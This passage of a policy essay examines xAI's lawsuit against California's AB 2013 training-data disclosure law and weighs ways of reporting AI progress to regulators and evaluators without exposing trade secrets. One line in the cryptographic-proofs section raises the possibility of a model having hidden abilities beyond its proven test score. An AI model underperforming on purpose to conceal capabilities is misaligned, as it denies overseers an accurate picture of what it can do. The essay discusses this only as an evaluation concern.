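xAI's main claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. xAI argues that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely, much as if the state had seized a piece of land. Alternatively, it argues that the law is a "regulatory taking", which courts assess by weighing the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. California offers no compensation, so xAI wants the court to block the law.

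xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the law is too vague. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the complaint asks whether a developer could satisfy the law by naming "the Internet" as a source. That is a fair question, but it hurts the property claim. If "the Internet" is a sufficient answer, the law takes nothing of value.

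### The March ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". In the Justia example, for instance, xAI's lawyers described what a developer might do but never said that xAI did it. Companies are reluctant to describe their secrets in a lawsuit, though courts can seal the relevant pages.

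The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. Commercial speech gets less protection than political speech, and he applied a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and demand no more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not a likelihood. He rejected the vagueness claim for now because the list of topics is fairly precise and xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

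The judge found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for an emergency order. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Their ruling is pending.

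The drug case is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to report costs, revenues and prices to the state, which publishes the information except for trade secrets. The state may publish trade secrets too if the public interest requires it. A lower court held that publishing them under this exception would be a taking, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed. Even the judge who dissented on the speech question agreed that there was no taking, because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public interest exception and no company could reasonably have expected absolute secrecy.

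xAI argues that *Stolfi* concerned reports to a government agency, whereas AB 2013 demands direct publication. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), which filed a brief supporting California, replies that Oregon passes most of what it receives to the public. That is a good answer on the speech claim but a weaker one on the property claim. Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, points out that Oregon has never actually published a trade secret.

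The precedent may not last either. PhRMA, the drug companies' trade group, has asked the Supreme Court to review it (PhRMA, 2026), and in June the justices asked for the federal government's views (Moreno, 2026).

On speech, the two sides mostly dispute how strict the test should be. California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for the test from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, which is more lenient than the one Bernal used. Under that test, a state can generally require purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a product, such as a breakfast cereal's ingredients.

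A law about progress toward AGI would be harder to defend as an ingredient label because whether a system is "close to AGI" is partly an opinion, unlike a test score, which is a fact. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a law that made social media companies explain how they treated hate speech, disinformation and other contested content, because the answers would reveal the companies' opinions. The argument that disclosure helps customers choose between products also does not apply to models kept for internal use, since customers cannot buy them. To require companies to publish information about unreleased models, a state would need to rely on public safety instead, and it should probably ask for measurements rather than a view on how near AGI is.

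### What the other developers published

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue. Sokhansanj describes both summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. The companies had already described their training data in similarly broad terms in the documents that accompany new models. For GPT-5, OpenAI listed public internet data, data from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic was a little more specific for Claude Opus 4. It gave a cutoff date for the internet data, said that the users whose data it included had opted in, and mentioned paid contractors and data it had generated itself.

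A rival could learn almost nothing from either list. xAI also posted a short disclosure "as a precaution". Its lawyers say the disclosure reveals no secrets, but they fear that California will demand more. Sokhansanj thinks that if the attorney general accepts the other companies' summaries, xAI will have to show why its own would be more damaging. This seems the most likely way for the property claim to fail, and the law would then survive because it requires so little.

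### Monsanto and the terms of the bargain

The leading case on trade secrets and regulators is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers have to register their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it submitted. It objected when Congress let the agency publish much of this data and use it in assessing competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but its answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto handed over the data:

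| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure take its property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would keep marked trade secrets confidential | Yes, and the government would have to pay |
| From October 1978 | The agency could publish health and safety data | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and still submitted its data because it wanted to sell pesticides. A legislature can similarly require AI developers to give officials valuable secrets, as long as the law states in advance who will see them and when officials may publish them. It should not promise secrecy and then withdraw the promise for reports developers have already submitted. The same reasoning favors announcing a public reporting duty before developers train the models it will cover.

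AB 2013 only partly does this. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before the governor signed the bill that September. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. xAI can reasonably say it did not expect to publish anything about the first two, but it had months of notice before it released the others.

The Supreme Court limited the bargain in *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had cited *Monsanto* to justify taking part of farmers' raisin crops, but the Court said that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. It distinguished pesticides because they are dangerous. Developers will presumably argue that chatbots are more like raisins. A company that keeps its best model in-house isn't asking for permission to sell it, so a law covering such models might have to rely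 on confidentiality instead of a bargain.

### Philip Morris and the ingredient list

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the best precedent for xAI. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand of cigarettes, in order of amount, and could publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. The federal government already received a combined list that did not identify brands, and kept it confidential. The companies had spent heavily on their blends and guarded the formulas closely. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the Massachusetts law took their trade secrets without compensation. The state gave them nothing in return except permission to keep selling a legal product, and it had not shown that publishing complete lists would do much for public health.

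The harm came from publication, so the case is not much of an obstacle to confidential reports about AI, but it is a bigger obstacle to a law that would make public how a developer trained its model. Publishing a model's results is safer, because the public can learn how well the model does research without learning how it was trained, just as a smoker can learn how much nicotine a cigarette delivers without learning the recipe.

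AB 2013 falls in between. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology notes that xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets, although xAI rejects the comparison with ingredient labels when arguing about speech. But a summary that mentions "licensed news articles" is much less useful to a competitor than a list of a brand's additives in order of amount. The Ninth Circuit also does not have to follow the First Circuit.

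### Argus Leader and requests for government files

A company that reports to officials may still worry that a competitor will get a copy from the government. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) makes this much less likely at the federal level. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps every year. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, but lower courts had applied the exemption only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

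A federal agency that promised confidentiality could therefore receive detailed reports on AI progress without much risk of having to release them. This should make developers more willing to be frank, but it also means that harmless facts will stay secret. Suppose a developer reports that AI does 40% of its research. Before 2019, a journalist could have argued that releasing one percentage would hardly help a competitor. Now the agency can refuse because the company keeps the number private and the agency promised to do the same. If Congress wants the public to see certain information, it has to require publication in the disclosure law. State agencies have their own public records rules.

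### What a rival could learn from six facts

A developer needs more secrecy for some facts than for others. Suppose a company has finished model E and could report six facts about it. The figures are invented, and "overseer" means a regulator or outside evaluator.

| Item | Report | What a rival learns | Why an overseer needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 50% time horizon of 40 hours | That this level is achievable, and how far behind the rival is | To see whether the model has reached a capability threshold |
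| Total compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | The size of the training budget | To apply legal thresholds and look for unreported training runs |
| Share of research done by AI | 55% of research compute | That research agents are worth their cost | To judge how far people still direct the research |
| Size of an efficiency gain | Same performance with a third of the compute | That a large improvement exists | To forecast when stronger models will arrive, including from smaller developers |
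| Experiments isolating its cause | New training data 2×, new architecture 1.25×, new learning algorithm 1.2× | Where to look for the improvement | To judge whether the gain can continue and whether AI found it |
| Training recipe | Full data mixture, code and settings | How to copy the model | To trace a dangerous behavior to its cause |

The three factors in the fifth row multiply to the threefold gain in the fourth.

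Some of these facts reveal others. If a rival knows that this level of performance used to take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, it can divide that by model E's compute and find the threefold gain. A law that required exact scores and compute to be published would therefore also reveal the fourth item.

The fourth item could be worth a lot to a rival even though it contains no method. Suppose the rival has 40 equally promising ideas for better training, each costs $5 million to test, and a success would be worth $400 million. It thinks that at most one idea works, and that there is a 20% chance that one does. The first test then has a 0.5% chance of success and is worth $2 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the rival doesn't run it. If the rival learns that somebody has found a large gain and concludes that one of its 40 ideas must be the right one, the chance rises to 2.5% and the test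 is worth $10 million on average, so the rival runs it.

Further details make the search cheaper:

| What the rival knows | Average number of tests | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 40 ideas works | 20.5 | $102.5 million |
| It is one of the 10 ideas about training data | 5.5 | $27.5 million |
| Which idea it is | 1 | $5 million |

The rival therefore saves $75 million by learning the results of the isolating experiments, and another $22.5 million by learning the recipe. Most of the saving comes from knowing what to investigate, which supports Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence about what was driving its progress.

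An overseer's needs are roughly the reverse. The first three items are enough for a warning, and the fourth shows how urgent the warning is. An overseer needs the fifth only when the cause of the acceleration is in doubt, and the sixth mainly after something has gone wrong. So a sensible law could require a company to publish scores, an approximate compute figure and the share of research done by AI. The company could then report the efficiency gain to a regulator in confidence and let evaluators read the rest at its offices.

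### Publishing ranges, or publishing late

AB 2013 already lets developers give the number of data points as a range. If model E's developer published only that it used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, the rival's estimate of the efficiency gain would run from 1.5 to 15, which is much less useful than knowing it is 3. But publishing the efficiency gain itself as a range would not help, because a rival that read "between 2 and 5" would still know that a large improvement existed and would start searching for it.

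Delay works better there. If ordinary progress halves the compute needed every eight months, the whole field will achieve a threefold gain in about 13 months, and after that the news is worth little. The Federal Reserve similarly waits about two years to name banks that borrow from its emergency lending window, so that the news does not start a run. Both methods take little effort and are well tested. However, 13 months is a long time in AI, so delay suits disclosure to the public but not to officials.

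### Reporting only to a regulator

Confidential filing is routine in other industries. Drug companies give the US Food and Drug Administration the details of how they make their products, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect the secrets they receive from AI developers. The legal protections are therefore mature, but technical review is less so. A regulator needs staff who can tell whether a filing makes sense, and people with those skills can earn far more at the companies they would be supervising.

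Nobody outside the agency can check its work, either. If officials misread the figures on model E, or felt pressure to ignore them, the public would not find out. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to publish its conclusion and the names of the companies that filed.

### Evaluators who can comment on redactions

An outside evaluator can read everything and publish its own conclusions. This method is promising but still new. METR's work at Anthropic shows that it is feasible, but that work was voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues found that even the best current audits reach only the lowest of the four levels of assurance they define. Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

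Outside review is considerably stronger when the reviewer has the right to comment on redactions. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. A statute could add a statement on whether the removed evidence points to faster or slower progress than the published evidence. Suppose the public part of a report puts the acceleration at model E's developer at between 1.2 and 2.5, and the evaluator writes that the redacted charts "favor the upper half of this range". Readers then learn which half the hidden evidence supports, without the method being revealed to a rival. The company would need a way to object if it thought the comment itself gave away a secret, but someone else should decide.

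### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can in principle prove a statement about a document or model without revealing the rest. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash. A developer could publish the hash of its full safety report today, and an auditor or court could later check that the developer had not rewritten the report. This technology is decades old and costs almost nothing, but it can't show whether the report is true.

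A more ambitious option is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the developer show that a particular hidden model produced particular answers to a test without revealing the model's weights. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published a system called zkLLM that could prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, but a long test involves thousands of much longer runs.

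Proving how a developer *trained* a model is harder still. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, also in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters is 40,000 times larger, and its training takes many thousands of steps on far more data. These proof systems could improve, but proving an entire frontier training run would require an enormous advance.

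A cheaper alternative is to use chips that can sign a statement of what software they ran. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature. But in October 2025 researchers broke the protection on several makers' hardware, using physical access to the machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000. The developer, which is the party the regulator needs to check, has physical access to its own machines.

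Even a perfect proof of a test score shows only that a model can do at least that well. A model that provably scored 30% might be able to score higher. A disclosure law mostly needs to rule out hidden abilities, which requires someone to try hard to get the model's best performance. The developer could also prove things about one model while using a better one that it never mentioned.

### Secrecy that hides risk, and regulators that leak

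Companies sometimes use trade secrecy to hide a problem. Theranos, a blood-testing company once valued at $9 billion, cited trade secrets when outsiders asked how its technology worked, and its machines were later found to be mostly unable to do what it claimed. An AI developer could similarly call its monitoring system a secret because the system is bad. The claim is easy to make, and few people can check it because they can't see the system.

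Judge Bernal wanted xAI to identify its actual secrets instead of describing what the industry in general might want to hide. A regulator could apply the same standard to each redaction. The company would have to name the secret and explain in confidence how a rival would use it, and it would face a penalty if the explanation was false. Model E's developer could easily meet this standard for its isolating experiments, but it would struggle to explain how a rival could profit from knowing that nobody reviews the AI's code.

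The opposite worry is that overseers will leak the secrets they hold. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole earnings reports that companies had not yet published. Traders used these to make at least $4.1 million. A regulator that held the training recipes of all five leading AI developers would attract much more capable thieves, including foreign governments, and would be a better target than any single company.

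Leaks also become more likely as more people have access. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 2% with 20 people and 39% with 500. Evaluators pose a further risk because the companies they assess like to hire them. The member of METR's team who had discussed a job with Anthropic could just as easily have been considering one at a rival. A law could require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, but this would make the work less attractive, and qualified people are already scarce.

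Sending officials less material would do more to prevent leaks. They could receive model E's scores, compute and share of automated research, which would do limited damage if stolen. The isolating experiments and the recipe would stay in the company's building. Illinois will let developers require auditors to review such material on site. Under this arrangement, the developer would control the room, the computers and possibly which files evaluators see, so evaluators would need a legal right to request documents the company had not offered and to interview staff without a manager present.
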